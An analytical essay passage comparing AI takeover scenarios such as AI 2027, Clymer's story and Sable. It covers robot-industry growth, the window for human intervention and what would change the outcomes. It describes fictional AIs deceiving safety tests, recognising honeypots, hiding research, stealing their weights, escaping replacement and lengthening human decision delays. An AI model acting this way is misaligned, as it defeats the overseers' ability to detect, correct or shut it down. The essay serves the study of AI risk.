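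This reply explains how rulers could ignore everyone else, but it doesn't establish that they would. Discussing his scenario with readers, Laine said that American leaders' view of themselves as freedom-loving was an important restraint on them. He cited a history of the British campaign against slavery, which found that early opponents were moved more by their idea of Britain as a free country than by arguments about the welfare of slaves. Such pride can protect powerless people, but the protection is fragile. In Laine's own story, the American elite's sense of duty is already fading in the late 2030s.

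A commenter suggested putting protections into law now, perhaps in a constitutional amendment, because they would be easier to win today than later. Well-aligned AIs might then enforce the law more faithfully than a president or dictator would. This could work even after human labour has lost its value, but only if the AIs put the law above their owners' instructions.

Competition between countries might still erode such protections. Laine argued that more intelligence in the world should make competition tighter and leave fewer spare resources. Another commenter answered that preserving human values would take a negligible share of an AI economy's resources, so a country could do it and still keep up with its rivals.

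Arithmetic supports the commenter on spending. Suppose two automated economies could each double every year by reinvesting everything, but one spends 1 per cent of its output on people. It grows by a factor of 1.99 a year instead of 2, so after ten years it is only about 5 per cent smaller than its rival. If it also requires human approval for major decisions, and this delays its expansion by a year, it will be about half its rival's size. Keeping people in charge might therefore set an economy back far more than feeding and housing them would.

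The objection therefore succeeds only if people act while their work still gives them leverage, or create protections that AI systems will uphold afterwards. Rival countries must also accept similar delays, or be evenly matched or peaceful enough for a slower country to survive beside a faster one. The pessimistic reply holds only if AI replaces soldiers and officials as well as factory workers. It also requires rulers who would use their new independence against their people, or rivals who would punish a country for keeping its people in charge.

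## How fast the scenarios let industry grow

A robot economy that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years. The world economy, which takes roughly twenty years to double, grows by about 40 per cent in that time. An AI whose factories grew at the ordinary pace would need human workers for generations, but with yearly doublings it might stop needing them in a few years. Published guesses about the doubling time range from hours to years, and most are based on a few comparisons.

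### From coached workers to self-copying machines

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), written at the research organisation Forethought, divides industrial growth under advanced AI into three phases: AI-directed human labour, autonomous robot factories and nanotechnology. AI 2027 cites earlier Forethought work on the subject and largely agrees with it, so the two forecasts are not independent.

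Davidson and Hadshar expect industry to take off after AI research does, and more slowly. AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, but Davidson and Hadshar think robots take between one and four years to do the same. Each round of results also takes longer when robots build robots than when AI improves AI.

While people still do the manual work, an AI can raise output by telling them how to do it. Davidson and Hadshar think this could increase physical output about tenfold within a few years. In studies of mostly manual jobs, workers three standard deviations above the average produce 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the average worker, so coaching everyone to that level would roughly double output. Firms two standard deviations above the average are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive, so better management might triple it. The manual workforce might also double as people who lose their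 office jobs move into manual work. These gains multiply to 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, which they round down to ten.

The gains probably overlap, since workers in a well-run firm already know what to do. David Manheim, quoted by a reader of *The Industrial Explosion*, objects that a few workers may be many times better than the rest, which would make the estimate far too low. But this gap would matter only if an AI could pass on the best workers' advantage through an earpiece, and telling a welder where the next seam goes doesn't give him a steadier hand. The gain also comes only once, because people can work only so efficiently.

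Growth can compound once robots do all the work of making more robots and the factories and machines robots need. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that such a system would double in about a year, given today's physical technology and unlimited AI labour to direct it. Their main evidence is American manufacturing, which in 2022 produced about $2.60 of value for every $5.40 of buildings and equipment it used. If all that value took the form of new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. They think AI management could shorten this doubling time by a factor of two to four, though other corrections lengthen it. The calculation leaves out the mines, power stations and railways that supply manufacturers, and these would also have to double.

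They also estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to earn the cost of building another. The simplest calculation gives five months. They lengthen this to one to two years, partly because a growing number of robots would run short of factories and machines. They then shorten it to about a year, because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay makes up part of a robot's cost. They put less weight on this method.

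AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* has a faster version, in which a $30,000 robot replaces labour that costs $30 an hour. The robot pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or six weeks if it works day and night. This assumes that it works as fast as a person. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) found that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower, which would lengthen the payback time to between 18 and 60 weeks. The payback time also measures only how soon an owner could afford a second robot. Manufacturers still have to build it, and they will run out of parts if every owner orders one at once.

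The doubling time could shorten as manufacturers gain experience. Across the whole economy, costs halve after production doubles about three times, and Davidson and Hadshar assume that when robots cost half as much to make, their number grows twice as fast. Starting from a doubling time of one year, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three would take 18 months, and the three after that would take nine months. After five and a quarter years, the robot economy would be 512 times its original size.

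If the pattern continued, the economy would become infinitely large after six years, so physical limits must stop it first. Davidson and Hadshar think energy would be the main limit. They calculate that 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion humanoid robots, if each used 100 watts, as a human body does. Their middle estimate is that the number of robots would be doubling every few hours before it reached that level, and their cautious estimate is every few days. They acknowledge that these estimates leave out factories and machines, which might become cheaper more slowly than robots.

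In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill doubt that natural resources would be the bottleneck on growth, because in the past people have found substitutes, used materials more efficiently or improved their mines. Those solutions appeared in an economy that took decades to double. An economy that doubles every year has to open as many new mines in the next year as it has opened in its whole history, unless it finds a substitute within months.

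In the nanotechnology phase, very small machines build larger things. Small objects are quicker to make, and Davidson and Hadshar use living things to estimate how quickly such machines could multiply. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar take days or weeks as the shortest likely doubling time. An intelligent designer might do better than evolution, as one reader suggested, but fruit flies and rats find their food ready-made and can't be directed to build things such as power stations.

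### What a million robots a month adds up to

AI 2027 estimates that its robot economy would take about a year to double if it were fully autonomous, and that it doubles faster than this because it can trade with the human economy. As a comparison, it notes that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. It says a one-year doubling time may dramatically underestimate the speed, because plants and insects can double in weeks. It suggests that the robot economy might eventually resemble an indigestible alga that doubles twice a day and covers the oceans in two months.

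The car factory is limited evidence of how fast an industry could copy itself, because it only turns ready-made steel and electronics into cars. A self-copying industry would also have to make those inputs, as well as presses, paint shops and steelworks, and some of the plants involved take much longer to produce their own weight in output.

Trade shortens the doubling time because the special economic zones can buy whatever they are slow to make, but it also keeps them dependent on people. In AI 2027, the robot economy therefore gets the most help from trade while human mines and power stations still supply it. An AI that broke with humanity at that stage would slow its own growth and risk its survival.

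In his interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo made a more recent comparison, to the computing power that AI companies use for training. It has grown about threefold a year, doubling every seven or eight months, without a war or a superintelligence. But it grew this fast partly because AI companies were taking a larger share of the chips that existing factories could make. A robot economy could also grow quickly by taking a larger share of the world's steel and motors, until it was using most of the supply.

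In AI 2027, the zones produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028, and the attack comes about 18 months later. The scenario doesn't give the total made in between, but it would be about 32 million if monthly output doubled every year, or about 61 million if it doubled every six months.

Cotra guesses that today's AI needs tens of millions of people. How many workers 32 million robots could replace depends on how fast the robots work. A robot that works 20 hours a day at a third of human speed does about 47 hours of human work a week, slightly more than a full-time employee. At a tenth of human speed, it does 14 hours. At these speeds, 32 million robots could replace between 11 million and 37 million workers. A superintelligence might make the robots much faster, but some of them would be weapons, and others would be building new factories instead of running the old ones. By 2030 there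 would also be far more AI to sustain than there is today.

How long the robots last matters even more. At a million new robots a month, only about 230,000 would be working at any time if each broke down beyond repair after a week, but eventually 36 million would be if each lasted three years. AI 2027 gives no lifespan, and the totals of 32 million and 61 million are both before any breakdowns.

### Nine doublings from today's output

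*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. A UBS analyst cited in *UBS Identifies When Humanoid Robots Will Invade Factory Floors* (2026) counted about 18,600 shipments, more than half from the Chinese companies Unitree and AgiBot. Going from 20,000 robots a year to a million a month is a 600-fold increase, or slightly more than nine doublings.

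AI 2027 doesn't require all its robots to be humanoids. According to Denain and Rivière, the world already makes about 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots a year, or about four million robots a month. But most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners, which can't help build a chip factory. Humanoids are a better starting point because they are meant to do the manual jobs that other machines can't. Kokotajlo expects a mixture that also includes mining robots, construction robots and driverless vehicles.

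Humanoid production doubled every six months between 2022 and 2025. At that rate, nine doublings would take more than four and a half years. Denain and Rivière think the trend is unreliable, because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity. They assume growth will slow and output will reach about 200,000 a year by the end of 2027. Reaching AI 2027's figure would then take six more doublings. The build-up in that scenario takes about a year, so output would have to double every two months.

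Governments have never made industry grow nearly that fast, even in wartime. Denain and Rivière compared the yearly growth of several industries before and after a sudden rise in demand. The last column of the table shows the later growth rates as doubling times.

| Industry | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 8 months |
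| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 5.5 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | None | 4.65 times | 5.5 months |
| US and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | None | 1.7 times | 16 months |

So the scenario can't rely on today's robot makers growing quickly and needs existing factories to switch to making robots. Denain and Rivière estimate that a plant could make about 0.09 humanoids a year per square foot, which is close to the figure for cars. Making twelve million humanoids a year would take about 130 million square feet, or roughly 24 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. The world makes around 90 million cars and vans a year, so converting about a seventh of its car factories would be enough.

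Ford took 8 to 10 months to convert its plant in Louisville from petrol cars to electric ones. In China a new factory can open in 6 to 9 months, so converting an old one saves little time. In most Western countries a new factory takes at least two years.

*How Quickly Could Robots Scale Up?* gives much larger numbers. One reader summarises its estimate as perhaps a billion humanoid robots a year within five years of converting the car industry. The same reader thought that American production of combat aircraft grew about tenfold in a year or two early in the Second World War, then slowed to roughly doubling each year. This suggests that converting factories allows rapid growth at first, but that the pace can't continue once the available factories have been converted.

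Parts are a bigger obstacle than factory space. Kokotajlo and AI Frontiers both argue that robots and cars use similar materials and components, which is mostly true. Denain and Rivière found one main exception, the precision reducer, a gearbox in each joint that turns a motor's speed into force. The world's entire output of suitable reducers would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, and the AI 2027 scenario would need 24 times that output. Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could increase reducer production 10- to 30-fold by 2030, since reducers need neither clean rooms nor the extreme precision of chips.

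They then estimate how many humanoids the world could produce a year by the end of 2030 if demand surged at the end of 2027. They consider 1.5 to 3 million clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible, and think anything above 15 million would require unusual luck. AI 2027's 12 million is slightly above their plausible range and arrives two years earlier.

Denain and Rivière assume, however, that ordinary people manage the work and that robots don't help build other robots. Kokotajlo and his co-authors guessed that superintelligences could convert an industry about five times faster than wartime governments did. Dividing Denain and Rivière's three years by five gives about seven months, which fits the story. A million robots a month is physically possible if that guess is right, but nobody has a way to test the guess. A superintelligence could plan a production line in a moment, but it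 would still have to wait for concrete to set and machine tools to arrive.

Business forecasts are far more cautious than the scenarios. According to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026), Goldman Sachs quadrupled its forecast in January 2024, to 1.4 million humanoids a year by 2035. AI 2027 has more than eight times that output in 2028. Some manufacturers do plan to expand long before 2035. Tesla, for example, plans a line for a million robots, due to start production at the end of 2026. But building the line doesn't guarantee useful work for that many robots.

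### Cotra's ten years and Lee's fifty

Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about how soon robots could replace people altogether. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years, has a median estimate of fifty years, and thinks there is a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

Cotra and Lee differ partly over why humanoid robots aren't yet very useful. Cotra thinks the main problem is the AI that controls them, as it was with self-driving cars. If she is right, an AI that learned to control today's robots could put every existing one to work. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too, especially the hands. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can make very precise movements. Robots can dance fairly easily, but they have trouble picking something up without crushing it.

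The evidence from early 2026 supports Cotra's diagnosis more than her timetable. Rivière and Denain found that robots were already delivering food, moving goods around warehouses and inspecting infrastructure, but most handling and assembly was still in the laboratory. The main bottleneck was transfer, the ability to use a learned skill on new objects or in new places, which is mostly a software problem.

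The company Physical Intelligence has taught a robot with no sense of force to open a lock with a key, which suggests software can make up for crude hands. But the robot took about five times as long as a person, and the company didn't show it opening any other lock. Its success rate averaged about 52 per cent across similar challenges.

Robots are getting better results where factories can control the surroundings. CATL, a Chinese battery maker, uses humanoids to plug connectors on floppy cables into battery packs, and claims 99 per cent reliability at human speed. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers with more than 99 per cent reliability, although an employee has to move it into position first. Rivière and Denain found no attempt to have a robot connect all the cables inside a computer case. An AI would have to maintain millions of such computers in its data centres.

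Lee worries more about repairs than about robot hands. A robot isn't worth buying if a motor in its elbow wears out after a week and it has to go back to the factory, whereas a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. Six years ago Lee wrote that Starship's pavement delivery robots seemed about to be everywhere. They worked well and needed no great breakthrough, but that still hasn't happened, and he suspects that maintenance and thin profits are among the reasons.

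Cotra asked Lee whether he would extrapolate the trend if everyone agreed that robot bodies were good enough and production was doubling every year. Lee said he would for manufacturing, where costs fall predictably as output grows, but not for reliability. Waymo's self-driving software could handle 99 per cent of cases ten years ago, but nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99 per cent. He thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the abilities of a person to between 100 million and a billion affordable robots. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has the same complaint about forecasts in general. He says that making something work at scale is "orders of magnitude harder" than pleasing the first few dozen customers.

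Their argument about tacit knowledge, or unwritten practical know-how, also depends on money. Cotra expects chip makers to teach it to AI because doing so would be profitable. Lee wasn't sure it would. He supposed that the factories had already automated most routine tasks and kept people mainly to fix faulty machines, so replacing them might save wages without producing many more chips. Cotra answered that AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the leading manufacturer, can make. Skilled workers are hard to find outside Taiwan, so machines that could do their jobs would let the industry build more factories in more places. Her case is strong for chips but weaker for the thousands of more ordinary parts that chip factories buy. She expects general-purpose robots to handle those by learning many jobs at once, much as language models learned to write essays and computer code from the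 same training.

Lee expects cheaper, specialised machines to do 95 to 99 per cent of most jobs while people do the rest. That would allow very rapid growth at first. But if machines do 99 per cent of the work and output then grows a hundredfold, the last 1 per cent takes as many people as the whole job takes now. An economy that doubles every year would reach that point in less than seven years. The last tasks therefore affect the growth rate as well as the date of self-sufficiency, because a robot economy that can't do them will run short of people however fast its factories can copy themselves.

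Cotra and Lee largely agree on what to watch over the next few years. Cotra would like graphs of humanoid production and of how robot hands are improving. If general-purpose robotics stopped improving, she would expect self-sufficiency by the robot route to take longer. She would also look for robots taking over more tasks in chip making and power generation. Lee would watch how many humanoids there are, what they can do, how much they cost and how easy they are to repair. He calls humanoids a "canary in the coal mine", because a company will buy a general-purpose body only for work that specialised machines can't do. He would take a rapid rise in their numbers, even with poor hands, as a sign that he was wrong.

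Humanoid robot production is a mixed early sign of fast industrial growth. It has doubled every six months, but mostly for customers who don't need the robots to do a job. Factories buy robotic arms because they work, and those sales, about 570,000 a year, take eight years to double. A better test would be repeat orders from factories that had already used humanoids for a year, since their owners would know how much the robots cost to repair.

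*Android Dreams*, published in November 2025 by a former member of Tesla's Optimus robot team, falls between Cotra and Lee. It predicts that robots will account for half of world GDP by 2045. In the launch post, reproduced in *AI for Robots Future Predictions*, the author expects general intelligence for robots by 2031 and more robots than people by 2045. Making about nine billion humanoids by then, starting from 16,000 a year, would require output to double about every 13 months for twenty years, even if none wore out. This is close to the growth rate in AI 2027. *Android Dreams* reaches its milestones later mainly because production starts from a lower level, without a superintelligence that converts the car industry in a year.

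### Skipping the factories

An AI might avoid most of this by building machines from molecules. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 paper *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* describes one way. A superintelligence works out how to design proteins that do particular jobs, orders them from commercial laboratories and persuades someone to mix them. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine that takes instructions, and the AI uses it to build better ones. The tiny self-copying machines that Cotra considers as an alternative to humanoid robots would be made in a similar way.

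If this worked, the AI would need a much smaller industry. A robot depends on mines, smelters, motor factories and gearbox makers in many countries, whereas a plant makes its own working parts from air, water, sunlight and a few minerals. Machines that did the same would also avoid Lee's last 1 per cent, because they would not need repair crews or telephone poles. An AI could start with a laboratory and a few human helpers, without the car factories or million-robot production lines that outsiders could notice.

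Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992) is the best-known technical case for building things molecule by molecule. The chemist Richard Smalley disputed it in a published exchange with Drexler in 2003, arguing that mechanical fingers could not place atoms one by one because the fingers would be too large and the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that the ribosome, which assembles proteins in living cells, shows that molecular machines can build to specification. Smalley answered that ribosomes and enzymes need water, and that living things have never made steel or crystalline silicon.

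Smalley's second point is a particular problem for an AI because it runs on silicon chips. Self-copying cells might supply it with fuel, materials and something like hands, but it would still need chip factories unless the new machines could build chips or it could move to some kind of biological computer. Davidson and Hadshar see a related difficulty. Bacteria double in hours, but they may be too simple to build up to complicated machinery, and even fruit flies, which have brains, can't run whatever software an AI writes for them.

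Time is the other difficulty. Lee thinks enough clever AIs would probably manage something eventually, though it might take decades. He compares the human hand to a bird. Aircraft outdo birds in many ways, but nobody can build one that lands on a branch and uses as little energy. Cotra thinks AIs much more intelligent than the best scientists might move faster than he expects, and she finds it hard to justify a very low probability for this route. They disagree about how many experiments an intelligent researcher can replace by thinking. Protein design best supports Cotra's view, since computers already do much of it. A whole organism that copies itself, follows instructions and survives outdoors can fail in many more ways than a protein, and each test takes at least as long as the organism takes to grow.

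## Why outside intervention comes too late in the scenarios

To stop an AI that still depends on them, people have to notice the danger, decide to act and carry out the decision before it can manage without them. Call the time until then *T*, counted from the day the AI starts working against its developers. Intervention can succeed only if

detection time + decision time + execution time < *T*

Suppose people would need two months to notice that something was wrong, three to agree on a response and one to shut the AI down, while the AI would need 24 months to become self-sufficient. People would then have 18 months to spare. The AI could eliminate that margin by finishing its mines, power plants and factories in a quarter of the time. It could also keep a committee undecided for an extra 18 months, or spread so many copies of itself that a shutdown took 19 months instead of one. Because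 the three delays add up, the AI only has to lengthen whichever is easiest. Building faster would reduce the delay it needs, but if people never agree on a response, it can become self-sufficient however slowly its factories multiply.

People have less time than this if the AI gains command of weapons before it is self-sufficient.

In AI 2027, the safety team notices Agent-4's behaviour in September 2027, the month it appears, and officials have already agreed to set up an emergency shutdown system. The AIs become self-sufficient some time after the end of 2028, so people have at least 15 months to intervene, and they lose because they make the wrong decision. In Clymer's story and the Sable story, people don't recognise what the AI is doing until it has attacked them, if they ever do. In gradual disempowerment, there is no attacker to detect, and each year people would lose more by stopping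 the machines.

| | AI 2027, race ending | Clymer | Sable | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of milestones | Software superiority, state capture, robot factories | Software superiority, human proxies, attack, robot factories | Human proxies, attack, robot factories, superintelligence | Automation of work and loss of human influence, together |
| Who supplies manual labour | Well-paid workers under AI direction, then robots | Hired laboratory staff, then recruited criminals and survivors | Bribed or deceived helpers and the ordinary workforce, then robots | Ordinary employees, until machines replace them |
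| Loss of effective control | After December 2027 | Early 2026 | Undated, probably before the virus escapes | No single date |
| Self-sufficiency | Between the end of 2028 and mid-2030 | About 2031 | Undated, probably within about three years of Sable's escape | No single date |
| Overt takeover | Mid-2030 | Mid-2026 | None announced | None needed |
| What blocks intervention | Inconclusive evidence, fear of China, trust in the AI's advice | Hidden copies, disbelief, war and pandemic | Secrecy, then dependence on Sable's medicine | Each step pays, and whoever stops falls behind |

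Six assumptions keep people from acting in time. Reversing them one by one shows which stories depend on each.

### Suspicion without proof

The safety team in AI 2027 has plenty of evidence against Agent-4 but can't prove that it is misaligned. Some of the team's tests are honeypots, which give the AI what looks like a chance to misbehave unobserved. They are shorter and simpler than Agent-4's daily work, so it recognises them and behaves well. The probes that detect its thoughts of takeover also raise false alarms. The team has deliberately trained other models to be deceptive and found that the deception survives further training undetected. Agent-4 could therefore be deceptive and still pass the tests, but this finding doesn't show that it is.

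Agent-4 reasons in "neuralese", streams of numbers that people can't read. AI Futures Project grants that the first AIs to automate AI research might still reason mostly in honest English, which would make misalignment much easier to notice and the story "importantly different and more optimistic".

Clymer's U3 would also fail if somebody proved it was misaligned before it took over its developer's data centres. Once it had copies abroad, people with that proof could only start hunting for them. Sable steals its own weights within days, so somebody would have to prove its misalignment almost immediately. Gradual disempowerment would continue despite such proof, because it can happen even with machines that do exactly what their owners ask.

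*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the If Anyone Builds It website, considers an agreement that would only keep open the option of shutting down AI research later. It advises against this because the situation may not become much clearer before it is too late. If that concern is right, governments have to decide while the evidence is still disputed.

### AI 2027's slowdown ending

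AI 2027 itself reverses the committee's decision in its slowdown ending, where two members change sides and the committee votes 6–4 to slow down.

OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running at first but locks the shared memory through which its copies exchange thoughts. The copies then have to write to one another in English, and weaker models read every message. OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside researchers, which quintuples its alignment expertise. They take frozen copies of Agent-4 from different weeks, isolate them and question each about its earlier research. The copies can't coordinate, so their lies contradict one another. The researchers learn that Agent-4 had mostly worked out how to read an AI's internal reasoning and was hiding the method so it could build a successor loyal to itself. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down.

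The committee therefore acts on suspicion and gets proof afterwards. In the race ending, members who want proof before acting leave the copies of the AI free to coordinate, which makes proof harder to get.

OpenBrain's next model, Safer-1, reasons in English. It speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. Safer-1 is misaligned too, but people can read its thoughts, and they use it to find better training methods. By January 2028 they have an aligned model, which helps build the next one.

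In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, superintelligence still arrives in April 2028, only four months later than in the race ending. By then the AIs have written most of the tests and safety arguments themselves, and if the new system were misaligned, its developers would find out too late. They are hardly better able to intervene than the people in the race ending, and things turn out better because the alignment work succeeded.

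The slowdown doesn't delay the factories either. AI Futures Project reasons that America builds roughly one million cars a month, so OpenBrain might make 100,000 robots a month if it converted a tenth of the car factories. OpenBrain expects to reach a million a month by mid-2028, about half a year earlier than in the race ending.

These robots ultimately answer to the Oversight Committee, which now consists of 10 to 20 technology executives and government officials, including the President. The full committee must approve any change to the AIs' rules. Each member can read the others' conversations with the models, which makes it hard to get an AI's help in plotting against colleagues. The committee allows a mostly fair election in 2028, but Congress could do little if all the AIs opposed it. Most people have escaped rule by a misaligned AI but depend on the committee's restraint, and the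 story leaves open whether the committee gives up its power or keeps it for good.

The writers don't recommend this path. AI Futures Project explains that they found this ending harder to write than the first because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point. They also think the ending relies on optimistic assumptions about alignment.

### If a pause didn't mean losing

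The race with China continues in the slowdown ending. In December 2027 diplomats consider a pause, and the story describes several ways to check that neither country is cheating. Each country could rely on spies, but they might miss a hidden server. Tamper-resistant devices could report what each chip was doing, but each country would have to let the other help design and install them. The simplest method is to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm it.

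If the two governments in AI 2027 agreed to pause AI research, each would still expect the other to hide some computing power. A secret cluster with 5 per cent of the original computing power would do research roughly 5 per cent as fast. It would make less than three weeks' worth of progress in a one-year pause but six months' worth in a ten-year pause, and the scenario's leading company needs only four months to get from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence. A long pause would therefore need much better inspections than a short one. In the story, neither government trusts the inspection methods enough, and they do nothing.

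The idea of slowing AI development has supporters outside fiction. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July essay that calls for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, so that superintelligence takes perhaps a decade to develop instead of a year. This would give people more time to notice problems and agree on what to do.

A working treaty in November 2027, when China offers one, would probably prevent the "race" ending. The two governments could restrict Agent-5 before most officials came to depend on it, and they would have much less reason to build special economic zones.

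The effect on Clymer's story is less certain. U3 attacks early because rival AIs are catching up, so a treaty that held them back would remove its reason to hurry. U3 might then wait for people to build its factories, as Agent-5 does. Sable also releases its virus because it fears a competitor. Less rivalry might make these AIs less violent in the short run without making them safer, unless people used the extra time to find them.

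A treaty between the leading countries would also weaken the pressure behind gradual disempowerment, but only if it covered ordinary automation. A treaty that limited only the training of new AI would still let companies replace workers with the AI they already had.

### If a rival AI told the truth and people believed it

In AI 2027, the only AI that sees through Agent-5 makes a deal with it. In Clymer's story, Claudius accuses U3, but officials attribute the accusation to commercial jealousy. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a variant written with the AI Futures Project at the start of 2026, explores what might happen if a loyal rival were listened to.

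Elaris Labs, one of two American competitors only a month behind OpenBrain, has an aligned model called Elara-3. After someone leaks the memo about Agent-4, the President orders Agent-4 and Elara-3 to test each other. Agent-4 has already altered its records, and it points out anything suspicious that Elara-3 has done. Human experts find the results ambiguous, but the government concludes that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned and orders OpenBrain to switch it off.

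Elara-3 doesn't provide conclusive proof, but it means the government loses less by acting without proof, because the government can give up its most capable AI and still have another. In AI 2027, by contrast, OpenBrain is so far ahead of its American competitors that shutting down Agent-4 would mean falling back on an older model.

Agent-4 has prepared for this by letting Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. It later leaks its weights onto the internet and offers its services to dozens of governments. More than a dozen accept, including Russia, India and Brazil, and some put it in charge of their weapons. Even so, Agent-4 and its Chinese ally estimate their chance of taking over at only 10 per cent, and their position would weaken as Elara-3 improved. They agree to leave Earth alone in return for three-quarters of the resources in space.

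This reversal turns a takeover into a negotiated settlement, but the scenario also makes alignment slightly easier and the American government somewhat more competent, so the loyal rival doesn't fully explain the different outcome. Until new chips are ready, the settlement also requires governments to shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power and cut high-speed cables between many of the remaining chips. Clymer's story would probably change in a similar way if officials believed Claudius early enough, because U3 would face an alert and well-equipped opponent before its pathogens were ready.

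### The Rogue Replication Timeline

A shutdown order is of little use if nobody can find all of an AI's copies. U3 and Sable both protect themselves with hidden copies, while Agent-4 in AI 2027 stays in its company's data centres. If governments could find and disable every copy, U3 and Sable would be much easier to stop, but the events of AI 2027 would hardly change.

Alvin Ånestrand's *Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025) is a version of AI 2027 in which rogue copies become a public nuisance long before any AI is superhuman. In mid-2026 somebody releases a model that can rent servers and copy itself without human help. By November about 100,000 copies are running. Roughly 70 per cent mainly make money, 20 per cent carry out cyberwarfare and 3 per cent have destructive goals. Governments can't remove them all without closing most data centres, which would be too expensive, so they target the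 most harmful copies and start monitoring computing power.

By early 2027 there are about a million rogue AIs. They include copies of Agent-2, which OpenBrain had kept to itself until the US government used it for cyberattacks. Some cloud companies notice that an AI is renting their machines, and one of them, or an employee, secretly sells access to the AI. Several countries make it a crime to pay or assist rogue AIs, and cloud providers have to check their customers' identities. The AIs often get around these rules by hacking, or by paying, persuading, deceiving or coercing people.

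Early misbehaviour therefore changes the start of the sequence, so that human proxies come before software superiority, whereas AI 2027 hardly uses them. But the danger doesn't stop companies from developing more capable systems. The leak of Agent-2 brings competitors to within two months of OpenBrain, so OpenBrain releases the model publicly in April to keep its position. In Ånestrand's *What if Agent-4 breaks out*, Agent-4 then escapes openly in October 2027, after discovering a plan to replace it with a safer model.

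The warning has more effect on the ending. Constant crises push the great powers to cooperate earlier and more sincerely than in AI 2027, and the world settles into two balanced blocs under superintelligences bound by a treaty. The governments in Ånestrand's scenario respond mainly to the damage itself. Public opinion differs only slightly from AI 2027, with 8 per cent of Americans calling AI the country's most pressing problem in April 2027, compared with 5 per cent.

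The scenario's rogue AIs are numerous but not very capable, and their public mistakes give officials practice that helps them prepare for Agent-4. An AI that could hide well wouldn't provide that practice.

### If growth itself caused alarm

In AI 2027 and the gradual scenarios, people welcome the robot factories for the profits, tax revenue and better weapons they bring. Governments could instead treat a falling need for human workers as a danger and refuse to let vital industries run without people. The AIs in AI 2027 could still control officials, but they would then have to overturn a rule that existed before they gained influence. Gradual disempowerment would slow or stop if enough countries followed the same rule.

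The rule would barely change Clymer's story, because U3 attacks before it has many robots. Sable gets its robots during an emergency, when enforcing the rule might mean letting hospitals and power stations close for lack of staff.

Such a rule would also have to cover more than robots. *Thoughts on AI 2027* criticizes the scenario for paying too much attention to humanoid robots when billions of people can already follow instructions. An AI that directed enough willing workers could expand its industry without an unusual rise in robot sales. It would still depend on those workers, but inspectors who only counted robots would miss the expansion.

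### If defenders had advanced AI too

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin objected that the leading AI in the scenario gains almost unlimited powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He pointed out that the scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and argued that a world with that technology should also be better at stopping a pandemic.

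Buterin suggested three protections against airborne disease. Ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps might cut transmission to a quarter. Sensors that tell people as soon as they are infected might cut what remained to a third, and stronger immune defences might divide it by another 1.5. Together these would reduce transmission by a factor of 4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18. In a population without immunity, one person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others, so an 18-fold reduction would bring that number to one or below, and outbreaks would die out. Buterin estimated the reduction at perhaps 10- to 20-fold, and at the low end measles would still spread.

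AI 2027's biological weapons are designed to spread quietly before a chemical spray triggers them. Buterin thought constant genetic sequencing of viruses in the environment would probably reveal them before then. He didn't claim people would easily win a biological war, but a good chance that the attack would partly fail might be enough to deter an AI that already had a powerful position to lose.

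He set three conditions for such defences to work. Local authorities must control physical security and not all be controlled by the leading AI, the AI must be unable to hack every defence at once, and it must not control information so completely that nobody wants to prepare. He was optimistic about defending against hacking, because software companies with tools as good as the attacker's could find faults in their programs before releasing them. To resist persuasion, people could run an AI loyal to them on their own devices to analyse what a more capable AI told them.

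Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, answered that nobody in the race ending knows how to make an AI loyal to anyone. If every superintelligence is misaligned, people will be asking the attacker to design their defences. The attacker could fund many impressive projects and neglect the few that would stop it.

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *The Industrial Explosion*, thought people might catch the AI withholding good defences. OpenBrain could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences and ask human experts for their own list. If the experts listed an excellent defence that the AI had left out, the company would have reason to suspect it and could train it not to hold back. Kokotajlo replied that experts disagree about such lists all the time. He argued that few people treat OpenAI's failure to adopt outsiders' favourite ideas for limiting its power as proof of bad intentions,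 and that OpenBrain's employees would find their AI's choices equally hard to interpret. Lukas Finnveden countered that pressure from a whole company would have more effect than complaints from a few campaigners. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be true if the company distrusted its AI, but he had imagined leaders who trusted it.

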